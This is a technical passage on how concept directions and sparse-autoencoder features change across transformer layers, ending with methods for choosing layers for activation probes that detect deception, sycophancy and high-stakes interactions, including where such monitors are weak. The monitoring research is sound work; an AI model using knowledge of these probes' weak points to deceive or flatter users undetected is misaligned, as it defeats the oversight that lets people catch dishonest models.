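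The drift was also uneven. The cosines between layers fell into three blocks in all four models, with boundaries at relative depths of about 0.25 and 0.70. The first boundary is roughly where the vectors stop getting better at separating concepts.

### A rotation fitted without any concepts

In five small 12-layer models, Oskin fitted one rotation per step between layers to about 250,000 ordinary token states, rather than to concept vectors, and then applied it to the concept directions. Predicting that the directions would not move explained 76% of the variation in their positions at the next layer, while the rotation explained 93%, so it accounted for about 70% of the change. The rotation's angle was about 29 degrees per layer, which gives a cosine of 0.87, close to what Gangloff measured in far larger models. On separate inputs, one rotation per step kept 98 to 99% of this agreement.

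A block adds approximately Ah to the hidden state h, where A is a matrix. A symmetric A only stretches the space along fixed axes, so the rotation must come from A's antisymmetric part. In Oskin's models, this part was almost as large relative to the whole matrix as it is in a random matrix (0.68 against 0.71). The amount of rotation is therefore about what one would expect if training did not discourage rotation.

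Once researchers have a shared rotation, they can undo it and study what remains. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) aligns each layer with a target layer in this way to isolate the steps of a logical deduction. The method assumes that these steps are nonlinear, and the alignment also removes any real change that is a rotation or reflection. Flipping one axis while leaving the others alone is a reflection, so a map fitted to data in which truth varies strongly could remove a real reversal of the truth direction. The map should therefore come from data on other concepts, or from text where the concept of interest plays little part.

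### Translating a layer into the model's output

Much of this work goes back to the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed in 2023 to fix the logit lens. They first measured how activations drift between layers, without reference to any concept. They computed the covariance matrix of the activations at each layer of Pythia 12B, then measured the cosine similarity between the matrices. Two outlier dimensions, introduced at layer 4, had such high variance that they dominated the comparison. With those two removed, the similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew.

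Covariance is only indirect evidence about concepts. A shared rotation changes the covariance even if every relation between concepts stays the same, and where activity spreads equally in all directions, a concept's direction can change without affecting the covariance. Outlier dimensions also affect comparisons between concept directions, since two directions with large components along the same outlier dimension will have a high cosine whatever their other components are.

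The tuned lens adds a translator to each layer l, consisting of a matrix A and a constant vector b:

logits = output matrix × normalize(A h(l) + b)

The matrix changes the coordinates, and the constant stands in for the average amount that later blocks would add. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) also uses translators, to turn the middle layers of three weather models into forecasts, and these translators need the matrix and the constant for the same reasons.

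Belrose and colleagues trained each translator to match the model's final predictions, without labels for the right answers. The translators' predictions were closer to the model's output than those of the logit lens and less biased towards particular words. The improvement can be large. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), accuracy at decoding middle layers rose from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

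Translators also provide a measure of drift. Belrose and colleagues applied each one to layers it wasn't trained on and recorded how much worse its predictions became. This penalty was small for nearby layers and tended to be smaller when the layers' covariances were more similar (rank correlation −0.78). It was larger when a translator moved from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them than when it moved the other way. Cosine similarity can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

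Later work found limits to what a translator reveals about the middle of a model. A translator is trained to predict the final answer, so it can use anything in a layer that helps predict that answer, including an intermediate step. If a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a middle layer may represent "heart", but the translator does better in training by turning that into "four". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes this objection, which comes from work by Gurnee and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

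The tuned lens doesn't simply copy the final output, though. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested it on artificial sequences whose correct next-token probabilities can be calculated. The lens's readings from early-to-middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's output was. Since the translators weren't trained on the correct probabilities, that information must have come from the model, and later blocks partly overrode it.

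Translators can also fail on unusual inputs. *LatentLens* (2026) trained them on image tokens in four language models connected to image encoders. The translators improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one model and did worse in the other three. In one of those three, scores fell by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31, even though the translators started as identity maps and were penalized for moving far from them. A layer map therefore needs testing on the kind of text it will be used on.

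### Carrying a direction to another layer

A layer map can carry a direction to a layer where one has no labelled examples. Suppose the map from layer l to a later layer m is

h(m) ≈ M h(l) + b

Adding a steering vector v at layer l changes h(m) by Mv, and the constant b cancels. The difference of means follows the same rule, because it is also a difference between activations.

A probe works differently because it computes a weighted sum. A probe w at layer m gives the score w·h(m). Substituting the map gives w·(M h(l)) + w·b, which equals (Mᵀw)·h(l) + w·b, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M (M with its rows and columns swapped). The probe Mᵀw at layer l, with the constant w·b added to its score, therefore gives the same score as w at layer m. Omitting the constant doesn't change the ranking of examples, or therefore the AUROC, but it shifts the threshold.

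Take M = [[1,0],[2,1]], which sends (x, y) at layer l to (x, 2x + y) at layer m. The steering vector (1,0) at layer l becomes (1,2) at layer m, while (0,1) stays (0,1). A probe at layer m that reads the second coordinate has weights w = (0,1). That coordinate equals 2x + y, so the equivalent probe at layer l is Mᵀw = (2,1). Between the two layers, (0,1) therefore keeps its direction as a steering vector but turns by about 63 degrees as a probe.

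The two rules agree on the effect of steering. Adding (1,0) at layer l raises the probe's score by 2, whether we compute the increase at layer m as (0,1)·(1,2) or at layer l as (2,1)·(1,0). Carrying the steering vector forward with Mᵀ would break this agreement, because the vector would stay at (1,0), 63 degrees from the correct (1,2).

To carry a probe forward instead of back, we multiply it by the inverse of M's transpose. A probe that reads the second coordinate at layer l becomes (−2,1) at layer m, since −2x + (2x + y) = y. This works only if M has an inverse. If the blocks have erased a coordinate, no probe at layer m can recover it.

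When M is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so probes and steering vectors turn together. When M stretches or shears the space, they change direction differently, so the measured drift depends on the estimator. For example, suppose the difference of means at layer l is (0,1) and the examples scatter equally in both directions, so the Fisher direction is also (0,1). Applying M leaves the difference of means at (0,1) but changes the shape of the scatter, which turns the Fisher direction by 63 degrees, to (−2,1), even though the map is exact and the concept has not changed. Large drift in trained probes but little in differences of means is therefore a sign that the space has been stretched or sheared.

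Researchers use the transpose rule to map output directions back to earlier layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) multiplies the direction for a word by the transpose of the tuned-lens matrix to judge whether an attention head's output promotes that word. According to the paper, this misses heads whose output promotes the word only after a later MLP has processed that output, because no linear map captures that step. Fitted affine maps can also carry steering vectors from one model to another, as in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025).

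### Prediction and intervention need different maps

The derivation treats M as a single matrix, but there are two natural ways to estimate it. Regression finds the linear map that best predicts layer m from layer l on ordinary text. The average Jacobian measures how much a small intervention on layer l changes layer m, on average. The two estimates are the same in a linear network but can differ greatly in a real one.

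For example, suppose a block has a single input h, which is always 1 or −1, and adds h³ to the stream. On these inputs h³ equals h, so regression finds a slope of exactly 1 and predicts perfectly. But the slope of h³ at both points is 3, so steering h by a small amount changes the block's output three times as much as the regression predicts.

Oskin measured this gap in trained models and found a cosine of only 0.44 between a layer's average Jacobian and the best linear predictor of what the layer adds. On artificial Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance, the cosine was 0.98, as theory predicts. Regression is therefore suited to carrying probes between layers, since probes only have to match scores on ordinary text, and the Jacobian is suited to carrying steering vectors.

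The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues applies the second approach to the final layer. For each layer, it averages the Jacobian over many texts, including effects on later tokens. The resulting matrix maps a small addition at that layer to its average effect at the end of the model. Petrowitsch and colleagues estimated the lens from 300 passages of up to 128 tokens. It takes more compute than the logit lens because each text needs one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream.

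Gangloff used the transpose of this matrix to find the direction at a middle layer that most raises the score of a target word. Adding this direction worked as the rule predicts. When Gangloff ranked all tokens by how much their probability rose, the target word had a median rank of 1, while random directions left it at median ranks between 3,500 and 106,000. The average Jacobian describes the effect of small additions, but steering vectors are often large. One can check a carried vector by adding v at layer l, measuring the average change at layer m, and comparing that change with Mv.

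### A good map does not show that the model uses the concept

Even if a map accurately predicts one layer's activity from another's, the model may not use the concept at both layers. For example, if only blocks 12 to 15 use a concept, a map from layer 12 to layer 25 may convert its direction perfectly, yet adding the converted direction at layer 25 has no effect.

A good translation into the output also doesn't show whether the model rotated its earlier state into the answer or wrote the answer as new content, because the decoder receives only the finished state. Oskin tested whether the late layers produce the answer by rotating what the middle layers hold. Between layers 8 and 11, the best rotation accounted for only 38% of the change in the token states, and 64% of the resulting state lay at right angles to any rotation of the earlier one. The model therefore mostly wrote the answer as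 new content. The arrangement of concept directions can still turn steadily while individual token states gain new content.

Interventions give better evidence. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions with the largest effect on the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then removed each from the model's activations. A direction's effect on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its effect on the model's output, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. Even the directions with almost no effect on the lens had some effect on the model. The lens therefore relied on features that the model uses, but it missed part of what those features do.

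A similar test for a single concept is to add v at layer l in one run and Mv at layer m in another, and compare how the model's answers change. The changes can differ even when the map is right, because a vector added at the earlier layer also passes through the attention in the blocks between, which can copy its effects to later tokens. A vector added at layer m skips those blocks.

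## Whether a concept keeps one direction or breaks into several

A model may use several features at different depths for what people call one concept, whereas a layer map treats the concept as a single feature whose coordinates change. For example, early blocks might represent negative words such as "awful", while later blocks represent a review's overall verdict. Both features separate negative from positive reviews, so a study of sentiment would pick up both.

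There are three simple possibilities, and they make different predictions:

| Possibility | Direction across layers | Texts that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| One feature persists | Stays the same | The same at every layer |
| One feature turns | Changes | The same at every layer |
| Several features replace one another | Changes when a new feature takes over | Different at different depths |

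A difference of means can't show whether a concept keeps one direction or breaks into several, because it averages whatever separates the classes at each layer. It can turn even when every feature persists. Suppose the word feature always lies along (1,0) and the verdict feature along (0,1). If the difference of means is (3,1) at an early layer and (1,3) at a later one, the cosine between them is 0.6. The difference of means has turned 53 degrees, though only the strengths of the two features have changed. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports an average of 2.21 stretches per concept, but that doesn't show which happens either, since one feature could strengthen, fade and strengthen again.

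Individual texts are more informative. "I expected an awful film and loved it" should activate the word feature but not the verdict feature.

### Matching features between layers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide candidates for the individual features. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

An encoder computes the strengths z, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. The directions d are the columns of a decoder matrix, and b is a constant. Researchers usually train a separate SAE at each layer. The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 500 at layer 10 may be unrelated to feature 500 at layer 11.

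The simplest way to match features across layers is by decoder cosine, which pairs each feature with the one at the other layer whose direction is most similar. Several features can then share a partner. One-to-one assignment pairs all the features so that their total similarity is as high as possible, but it gives every feature a partner, even one that is new at its layer. Co-activation matching pairs features that are active on the same tokens, which requires running the model on text.

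Whether a concept appears to keep one direction or break into several depends partly on the method. Matching features by decoder cosine picks out directions that persist, so a feature that has rotated may be counted as a new one. If a feature rotated at the rate Gangloff measured for concept vectors, with a cosine of about 0.89 per layer, it would fall below a matching threshold of 0.7 after four layers, even if only its coordinates had changed.

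Co-activation can track a feature across layers when its direction changes in this way, but it may also link different features that occur in the same texts. For example, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) pairs a layer-2 feature for brands such as HTC with a layer-3 feature for technology terms in general, with a similarity of 0.58.

### Early evidence that features persist

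In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched features one-to-one across layers of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. They chose the matching that minimized the total squared distance between the paired features' weights. They first rescaled each feature by its activation threshold, because activations and thresholds both grow with depth.

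To test the matches, GPT-4o mini rated how similar the paired features' published descriptions were, from 1 (different topics) to 3 (the same thing). For matches starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

Before layer 10, almost no pairs received the top score. This may be partly because the SAEs differed in how many features were active per token, with averages of 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar averages, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better.

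They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activations at one layer, moved each feature's strength to its match in the next layer, and decoded with that layer's dictionary. From layer 10 on, this hardly increased the model's prediction error, but reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching did as well or better. The test therefore mostly shows that a single block changes the residual stream only a little.

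Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used the cosine similarity of decoder vectors to match each active feature at a layer's output to its nearest feature in the layer's input, attention output and MLP output. They called a feature inherited if only the input match was active, newborn if only attention or MLP matches were active, and processed if the input match and at least one of the others were active.

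Inherited features became more common from layer 16 on, while newborn features from the MLP declined after layer 18. Overall, though, the most common result was that none of the matches was active. The same feature could fall into different groups on different tokens.

Laptev and colleagues then tested whether the matches were causal by subtracting a matched feature from the activations and checking whether the later feature switched off. Removing the best match switched it off much more often than removing one chosen at random from the best five. When a feature had active matches in several places, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off.

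Some of the traced chains look more like one feature replacing another than a single feature persisting. One chain ends in a layer-24 feature for particle physics. Its layer-7 feature has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with the layer-6 feature it supposedly came from, which concerns dark matter. A cosine of 0.30 is well above the 0.08 or so that the best of 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would reach, but it is weak evidence that one feature persisted.

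Another chain begins with fashion features and reaches a feature for London at layer 12. Steering with the London feature can produce text about fashion, which suggests that the features are related even though the meaning has changed.

### The shared-seed objection

The Gemma Scope results may overstate how many features match between neighbouring layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report learning from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. SAEs at neighbouring layers therefore began with the same random directions and then trained on similar activations. If many different dictionaries fit the data about equally well, this shared start can lead both SAEs to similar dictionaries.

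Separately trained SAEs can become much more alike when they start from the same dictionary. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), a shared start reduced the distance between their matched dictionaries from 0.200 to 0.112 in Pythia-160M and from 0.433 to 0.068 in a vision model. The starting dictionary came from clusters in the data, so a shared random start might have a smaller effect.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer and data, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The paired SAEs shared only 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, where each SAE had about 33,000, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each had about 131,000.

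These figures serve as a baseline, like the noise floor for a concept direction. If only 42% of features match between two SAEs trained on the same layer, a 42% match rate between two different layers is no evidence that the features changed. The right baseline for Gemma Scope is unknown because its SAEs share a seed, which may have raised their match rate above that of independent SAEs.

But the shared seed is unlikely to explain all of the evidence for persistence. If it did, features would tend to keep their numbers from layer to layer, yet Balagansky and colleagues found large errors when they paired features by number. The removal tests are also harder to attribute to the seed, which can influence which directions two dictionaries contain but can't make the residual stream carry a direction from one layer to the next. Laptev and colleagues found a similar rise in inherited features in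 Llama Scope, a separate collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The number of persistent features is much less certain, and estimating it would require SAEs trained from different seeds at each layer.

### What counts as the same feature

A missing match can also mean that two SAEs divided the same space in different ways. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared almost every time, while a smaller group almost never did.

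The unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions and often responded to punctuation or word fragments. Individual features were hard to reproduce, but together they occupied similar subspaces in every run.

This can happen whenever a group of features occupies several dimensions. Suppose one SAE describes a four-dimensional space with the directions (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), and another uses (1,1,1,1)/2, (1,1,−1,−1)/2, (1,−1,1,−1)/2 and (1,−1,−1,1)/2. Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no pair reaches a matching threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same space.

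A study of whether features persist across layers should therefore start with features that reappear across seeds at their own layer, and compare the others as subspaces. This matters more for large dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match under another seed fell from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 features to 54.5% in one of 32,768.

A decoder cosine of 1 doesn't establish that two features are the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have the same decoder direction but never be active together. For example, an SAE might split a feature for family words into two with the same direction, one active in stories about mothers and the other in all other stories. Two features can also always be active together while their directions are at right angles.

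Suvorikova and colleagues compare two SAEs by calculating how much of each feature's activity corresponds to each feature in the other SAE, rather than deciding whether two features match. In one example, two features both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost all of the first feature's activity (98.75%) corresponded to the second, but this accounted for 54.76% of the second feature's activity. The shares also depend on the text, and in 91 of 120 tests they differed between stories about animals and stories about families.

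These comparisons were between SAEs at the same layer. Co-activation works between layers without any change, but decoder cosine first needs a map between the layers if their coordinates have rotated. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the model's output.

### Training one autoencoder on all layers

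Training a single SAE on activations from all layers avoids the need to match features between layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, treating the activations from each layer as separate training examples. Each feature then has one fixed direction, and researchers can record the layers where it is active.

Lawson and colleagues found that a feature was usually active at only one layer on a given token, although they had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. The layer mostly depended on the token. Over ten million tokens, individual features were active at many layers, and the variance of a feature's layer number was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features together. The variance within a single token was only about 1 to 10% of the feature's total.

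This pattern could come from one feature replacing another, or from a single feature whose direction turns across layers. An SAE with fixed directions can represent a turning feature only by using one direction for a few layers and then switching to another. These SAEs also kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature could drop out of the top 32 while its direction was still present.

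Lawson and colleagues applied the tuned lens before the SAE to test whether changes of coordinates between layers explained the result. Features then stayed active over more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern remained, so the coordinate changes that the tuned lens captures explain at most part of the result.

A crosscoder makes the opposite assumption. It gives each feature one strength per token, shared by all layers, but a separate direction at each layer. A feature is therefore identified by the texts on which it is active, and its direction can change between layers.

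Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. The decline was often gradual, and many features remained substantial across most of the model. The features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still changed considerably, even at layers where the feature was strong. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

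These results suggest that some features change direction across layers, although a crosscoder may also combine different features that are active on the same texts. A gradual increase in a feature's strength doesn't show how the feature formed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes features that persist from features that several layers build together. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether several layers had built a feature or one layer had produced it and later ones had amplified it.

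A large decoder vector at a layer also doesn't show that a feature depends on that layer. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models. For each feature, they divided the sum of its decoder vectors' lengths by the longest length, which gives a score from 1 (one layer) to 8 (all layers equally). The average was above 7. They then blanked the input from one layer at a time and calculated the same ratio for the resulting changes in the feature's strength, which averaged about 2.

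The second score measures where the crosscoder reads a feature, which may not be everywhere the feature is present. A feature for digits scored 1.0, although the model probably represents digits at many layers. If several layers contain the same information, the crosscoder needs to read only one of them.

Demou and colleagues roughly doubled the second score by linking a feature's weights across layers and randomly blanking layers during training. In the revised crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B, a feature for US states and cities scored 6.9. But random blanking rewards features that draw on many layers, so part of the increase comes from the training method.

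### Removing a direction and retraining

You can also test for splitting without an SAE, which takes less compute. You fit a probe at one layer and remove its direction from every activation, replacing h with h − (h·w)w, where w is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. You then train a new probe on what remains and score it on examples that neither probe has seen. If the new probe scores well, the first direction didn't carry all the information about the concept.

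Retraining the probe after removing its direction is essential. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that removing the direction does not remove the information the probe read, so the effect of the removal can't show whether the model needs that information.

But a second successful probe doesn't prove that there is a second feature. In the earlier example, the best probe, (1, −0.8), was tilted to cancel noise and had an AUROC of 0.88. Because of the tilt, removing its direction leaves part of the class difference behind, so a new probe still reaches 0.63 even though the classes differ along only one direction.

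Removing the difference of means creates the opposite problem because it makes the class averages equal. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no linear probe can then do better than guessing, however many features contributed to the difference.

You can test whether two kinds of example share a direction by computing one direction from the pooled examples, removing it, and retraining a probe on each kind separately. Suppose negative words move the activations by (1,0) and negative verdicts move them by (0,1), with equally many examples of each. The pooled difference of means is (0.5,0.5). Removing its direction leaves a difference of (0.5,−0.5) for words and (−0.5,0.5) for verdicts. These cancel when pooled, so a probe retrained on all the examples fails, but one retrained on either kind alone can still succeed. If both kinds had moved the activations in the same direction,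 removing it would have left no difference for either.

Noise in the first estimate can also look like a second feature. If f is the noise floor at the sample size used, removing the estimated direction leaves a fraction √(1 − f) of the true difference. When f is 0.76, almost half of the difference remains. This leftover shrinks with more examples, but a real second feature does not. The scores also need to be compared with scores from shuffled labels.

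Because a concept's direction drifts across layers, each layer needs its own direction. Two common ways to remove a direction are plain projection, which is used here, and least-squares concept erasure. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that plain projection suits editing a single vector, whereas least-squares concept erasure accounts for the covariance of the activations and is better suited to a whole dataset.

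Repeating the test on stored activations shows at which layers more than one direction carries the concept. Finding out whether a later direction depends on an earlier one requires removing the earlier direction while the model runs, then retraining probes at every later layer. If a single feature persisted across layers or only changed direction, the later probes should score poorly. If their accuracy recovers, the later blocks had another source for the concept. That source could be a separate feature, or related information from which the blocks rebuilt the original feature. Checking which texts the recovered probe detects can help distinguish these two cases. For example, a probe that now detects negative verdicts but misses negative words suggests a separate feature.

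## Choosing a layer for detection

The standard way to choose a layer for a detector is a layer sweep, which takes little compute because one pass through the model produces the activations of every layer. The results are harder to interpret because neighbouring layers often have nearly equal scores, so the top score may be due to chance. The layer that does best on the training data may also not do best on other text.

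### The usual procedure

A careful sweep has five steps:

1. Split the examples into a training set and a test set, keeping related examples together.
2. Using only the training set, cross-validate a probe at every layer. Five-fold cross-validation divides the training set into five parts, fits the probe on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has had its turn.
3. Choose the earliest layer whose score is within error of the best.
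4. Fix that layer and refit the probe on the whole training set.
5. Score the probe on the test set, then on data of a different kind.

Splitting related examples between the training and test sets can make the scores too high or too low. Suppose a dataset contains five paraphrases of each claim, all with the same label. If four of them are in the training set, a probe can classify the fifth by its topic, which makes the score too high. If the dataset instead contains matched pairs with opposite labels, a probe that has linked a topic to one member's label will tend to give the other member the same label, which makes the score too low.

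Test data can overlap heavily with training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) made long test prompts by inserting requests for cyberattacks into computer code. Of 2,147 such prompts, they dropped 1,711 because the requests also appeared in the training data, leaving 436.

When two layers are compared in step 3, the relevant standard error is that of the difference in their accuracy on the same examples. Suppose that, out of 200 examples, one layer's probe gets 170 right and another's gets 174. The probes disagree on 12 examples, and the second is right on 8 of them and the first on 4. The difference in accuracy is 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.017, so the two layers are practically tied. Treating the scores as independent would roughly double the standard error, to 0.035, and make real differences harder to detect.

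Always choosing the earliest of the tied layers keeps the choice from depending on which one happened to score highest. It also lets a monitor raise an alarm before the rest of the model has run. But the earliest tied layer comes just after layers where the probe does worse, so a layer from the middle of the tied range may be safer if the model needs a few more layers to process new text.

### Three behaviours in one model

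Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, followed most of this procedure for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, they put each of 306 true facts after a system prompt telling the model to be either honest or deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each fact and probed the rest, so the probed text was identical in both cases. For high-stakes situations, they used messages written by GPT-4o, such as requests to assess the risk of a dam failing or to help design a park. For sycophancy, they used exchanges in which a professor states a belief and the assistant either goes along with a false belief or gives the truth.

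At each of the 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio averaged the activations over the relevant tokens, computed the difference of means, and measured its AUROC by five-fold cross-validation, keeping each pair in the same fold. They chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, then trained five kinds of probe there. The last two columns show the best of the five.

| Behaviour | Layer chosen | Cross-validated AUROC | Test set of the same kind | New kind of data |
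|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 0.976 | 0.879 |

This rule takes the maximum and uses depth only to break exact ties. For deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. The rule picks layer 12, which beats layers 11 and 20 by at most 0.004. With about 245 training pairs, an AUROC of 0.996 has a standard error of about 0.003, so the data can't reliably separate these ten layers. The usual error estimate, based on the spread between folds, doesn't work here either, because a layer that scores 1.000 in every fold has no spread, and no layer with a lower score would count as within error of it.

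Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the best layer comes later for more complex behaviours, because detecting high stakes requires information about a whole situation, while detecting deception only requires recognising a persona. The deception result supports this only weakly, because layer 20 also detects deception almost perfectly and layer 12 was chosen only by the tie-breaking rule. The layer at which a behaviour's score levels off would be a better measure of complexity than the layer at which it peaks.

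In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule on the same high-stakes training data, which they created. They cross-validated a probe trained on averaged activations from Llama-3.3-70B, but chose the layer by accuracy instead of AUROC. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then slowly declined. They used layer 31 because an earlier run had picked it and moving by one layer makes little difference.

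The two studies chose very different relative depths for the same concept, 0.39 in the 70B model and 0.63 in the 8B model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model may compute the stakes at an earlier relative depth. But the studies also used different estimators and scoring measures, and either difference could move the maximum by many layers when scores vary little across layers.

Both studies also used one simple probe to choose the layer, then used that layer for other probes. McKenzie and colleagues' main detector was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Bajwa and Poesio note that choosing the layer with the difference of means mildly favours that method in their later comparisons. It is safer to sweep the layers with the kind of probe one intends to use.

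The sweep should also use a score that suits the detector's purpose. A monitor that reads every conversation must raise few false alarms, but AUROC gives most of its weight to thresholds that would produce many. On Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes test set, difference of means and logistic regression had similar AUROCs, 0.962 and 0.993, but at a threshold with 1% false alarms they caught 40% and 86% of the high-stakes messages, respectively. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, address this by measuring the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale of false-alarm rates, from 0.1% to 10%.

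### Why the best score in a sweep is too high

Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours layers that got lucky. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.85 at each of 32 layers, and we test each probe on 200 examples. The standard error of one score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025

If all 32 layers have the same true accuracy and their errors are independent, the highest score will be on average 2.07 standard errors above the true value. The best layer will therefore appear to have an accuracy of about 0.90, which is 0.05 too high.

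Real layers aren't independent. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, and all the probes face the same 200 examples, so an unusually easy test set raises every score together. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the part of the bias due to picking the best layer shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between layers | Average bias of the best score |
|---|---|
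| 0 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 0.017 |

Using 2,000 test examples instead of 200 also reduces the bias, from 0.052 to 0.017 even if the layers are independent. Trying more options at each layer increases it. Two estimators and three ways of combining tokens at each of 32 layers give 192 scores, and if these were independent, the best would be about 0.07 too high.

Measurement error makes the choice of the best layer uncertain, as well as its score. If one layer has a true accuracy of 0.87, the other 31 have 0.85, and their errors are independent, the better layer scores highest only about one time in eight. Correlated errors make it more likely to score highest, because they largely cancel when we compare two layers. Even so, which layer scores highest is poor evidence of where a model represents a concept.

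Cross-validation doesn't remove this bias, because the winning layer's cross-validated score is still the highest of 32. It only keeps the bias out of the test set, so the score to report is the one from step 5. The table for Bajwa and Poesio has a mild form of the same bias because it shows the best of five probes on each test set. For the 2,984 high-stakes conversations, this adds less than 0.01.

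Some papers choose the layer on the test set. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of probe on six datasets in seven models and reported the test accuracy at whichever layer had the highest test accuracy. It used a separate validation set only to tune the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights. Its own method averaged 87.4% across all models and datasets, and the closest competitor averaged 87.1%. All three methods benefit from this selection, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the accuracies themselves. But the 0.3-point gap is small enough that choosing the layer on the validation set could change it.

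### How much the layer matters

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes to compare the choice of layer with other choices. Like Bajwa and Poesio, they had the model read true facts under an honest and a deceptive system prompt, and trained probes to tell which prompt the model had seen. They call the two prompts an instruction pair. The default honest prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the deceptive one replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive".

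They varied the instruction pair, the set of facts, the tokens the probe reads and the layer, then scored the probes on answers from three deception datasets. They used an analysis of variance to divide the variance in AUROC among these four choices. The layer's share, for example, is the variance of the layers' average AUROCs divided by the variance of AUROC over all probes.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
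|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Variance is measured in squared units, which exaggerates the contrast. The square root of 2.7/70.6 is 0.20, so changing the layer in Gemma typically had about a fifth of the effect of changing the instruction pair. In Llama it had a little under a third. If changing the instruction pair typically moves the AUROC by 0.10, changing the layer moves it by about 0.02 in Gemma and 0.03 in Llama, which is small but as large as many of the improvements that papers on probes report.

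These shares also depend on which settings Natarajan and colleagues tried. They probed Gemma at only three of its 42 layers: 20, 25 and 31, at relative depths of about 0.48, 0.60 and 0.74. If accuracy climbs through the first third of a model and then levels off, it will barely differ between these three layers. The share due to the choice of layer would be larger if the sweep included layer 3.

The range of prompts may have had the opposite effect. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 instruction pairs, including seven controls about behaviour that isn't deceptive. Poor pairs increase the variance due to the prompts, which makes every other choice look less important. The result is good evidence that someone who has already settled on the middle or later part of a model should work on the training prompts before the layer, but it isn't evidence about the early layers.

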